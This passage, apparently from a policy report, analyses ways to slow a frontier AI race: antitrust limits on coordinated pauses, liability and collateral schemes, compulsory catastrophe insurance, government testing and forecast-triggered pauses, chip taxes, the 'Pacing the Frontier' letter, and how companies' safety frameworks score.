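American companies that agreed among themselves to pause might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may discourage even cooperation that clearly improves safety. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) then warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to ask the government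 to set a common pace.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Holding developers liable makes them count the harm they do, but only up to what they can pay. Tan suggests making them post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To make a state as careful as society would want, the collateral would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each state. In the illustration, that is $100 trillion, which Tan admits nobody could post.

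A smaller deposit than Tan's formula implies might be enough. The formula subtracts the deposit only when the AGI turns out to be unsafe, so stopping a race for a $3 trillion prize would take $26 trillion. But Tan describes the state forfeiting the money after any uncertified launch, safe or not, which would lower the required deposit to $2.6 trillion. That is still far more than any AI company could post, and states would need someone with the power to make them pay.

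He also proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. In the $3 trillion race, neither state would want to go first if the loser got at least 48 percent. But a winner powerful enough to take everything could also break the agreement.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers can reduce harm on balance, even though insurance usually makes people less careful. Policyholders have less reason to prevent damage that an insurer will pay for, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce harm overall only if companies take too little care to begin with and the insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes.

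Insurers can prevent losses by charging careful customers less, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their work and refusing to insure those who ignore safety rules. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout says such cooperation is the exception. Critics of relying on insurers to prevent losses describe some that charged too little for risky business to win customers, or that encouraged box-ticking instead of real safety.

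Whether insurers reduce harm depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. For AI, Trout recommends a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A company that could never pay for such a disaster has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. He would have one specialized insurer cover all the leading developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. It could pay for research that makes all its customers safer, and they couldn't leave for an insurer with laxer rules. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owns.

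This could work for medium-sized disasters, but it looks less promising for the largest ones. In the opening example, the developer would need $500 billion of insurance on top of its own assets before the $5 billion precaution paid for itself. Private insurers probably won't cover much more than $50 billion. With that much cover and a premium that exactly reflected the risk, the precaution would save the developer $250 million in premiums, raising its total gain to only $2.75 billion.

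An insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that skipped the precaution. If the law banned uninsured developers from operating, the refusal would be as serious as losing a license. But the insurer's losses are capped too. If it could lose at most $50 billion, it would gain only $250 million from the precaution, so it would have little reason to make the developer spend $5 billion on it.

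Government insurance could cover larger losses, but it often does little to reward care. Trout notes that the American programs for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, so a careful company pays about as much as a careless one. Governments also find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, and a company that expects to be rescued has less reason to take precautions.

### Public rules

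A government can require a precaution even if the developer could never pay for the harm, and it can apply the same rule to all the developer's domestic rivals. The developer then bears the cost but doesn't fall behind those rivals.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent experts test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei compares this to the regulation of aircraft. He also warns that if detailed rules are written in advance, companies may spend 95 percent of their compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little. Anthropic has had this problem several times with its own voluntary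 rules.

Testing what a model can already do may come too late if the danger arises during development. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasting systems access to companies' code and research notes so that they can estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next year. A company would have to pause if the estimate went above a set level, and could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

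The best AI systems are about as accurate at forecasting as the median member of the public, so Abaluck would add human superforecasters until AI matches them. He regards a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year as clearly intolerable, but leaves the exact threshold open. He acknowledges that a forecast of the danger doesn't show which response would reduce it. A regulator would still need to estimate the risk with and without a pause, as in any cost-benefit test.

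IFP proposes a narrower pause. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work and to bringing existing AI to more users. IFP also says policies should avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, which rules out relying on voluntary action.

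Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. The tax would fall on harmless and dangerous uses alike, so it would be a crude way to discourage risk. But the research would benefit every developer, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

National rules can't end a race between countries. A government that fears falling behind may be as reluctant to slow down as the companies it regulates.

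### What developers say and promise

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signer list had 1,134 names on July 28, about three-quarters of them from Anthropic or OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). IFP later counted more than 1,300.

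The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing AI as it grows more capable was "in everyone's interest". In June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

A company's support for common rules is weak evidence of what it would do alone. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, points out that companies may want such rules because they ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company with this motive may also be sincerely concerned about safety. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that binds everyone, but keep racing until there is one.

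Companies make more specific promises in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Companies revise these frameworks, so details may have changed.

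None of the 12 companies said what probability of a given harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But a company using either definition could accept a 1-in-10 chance of such harm or insist on less than one in a million, so outsiders can't tell whether it would take the $5 billion precaution.

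The companies' promises to stop were also loose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest for these promises, with 50 percent each. OpenAI promised to halt development at the level of danger it calls critical, and Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. Meta's promise covered only models that would uniquely make a catastrophe possible, and xAI said only that it might temporarily shut a system down.

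OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer already had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and that it might lower its requirements in that case. This applies the argument against pausing alone to safety standards, and it has the same weakness. If every company has such a clause, one careless developer can give all the others a reason to lower their requirements.

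The Hugging Face break-in showed how much discretion a company keeps under such promises. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have reached OpenAI's critical level, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode reached that level. The company did deactivate the unreleased model involved and restrict researchers' access to it.

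The legal penalty for breaking such a promise is small. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. At the maximum fine, 5,000 violations would cost as much as the $5 billion precaution.

Employees may put more pressure on developers than fines do. Some OpenAI researchers who signed the July letter went further than its text, according to Axios. Leo Gao said that people must coordinate to slow the race if they want to survive it. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.
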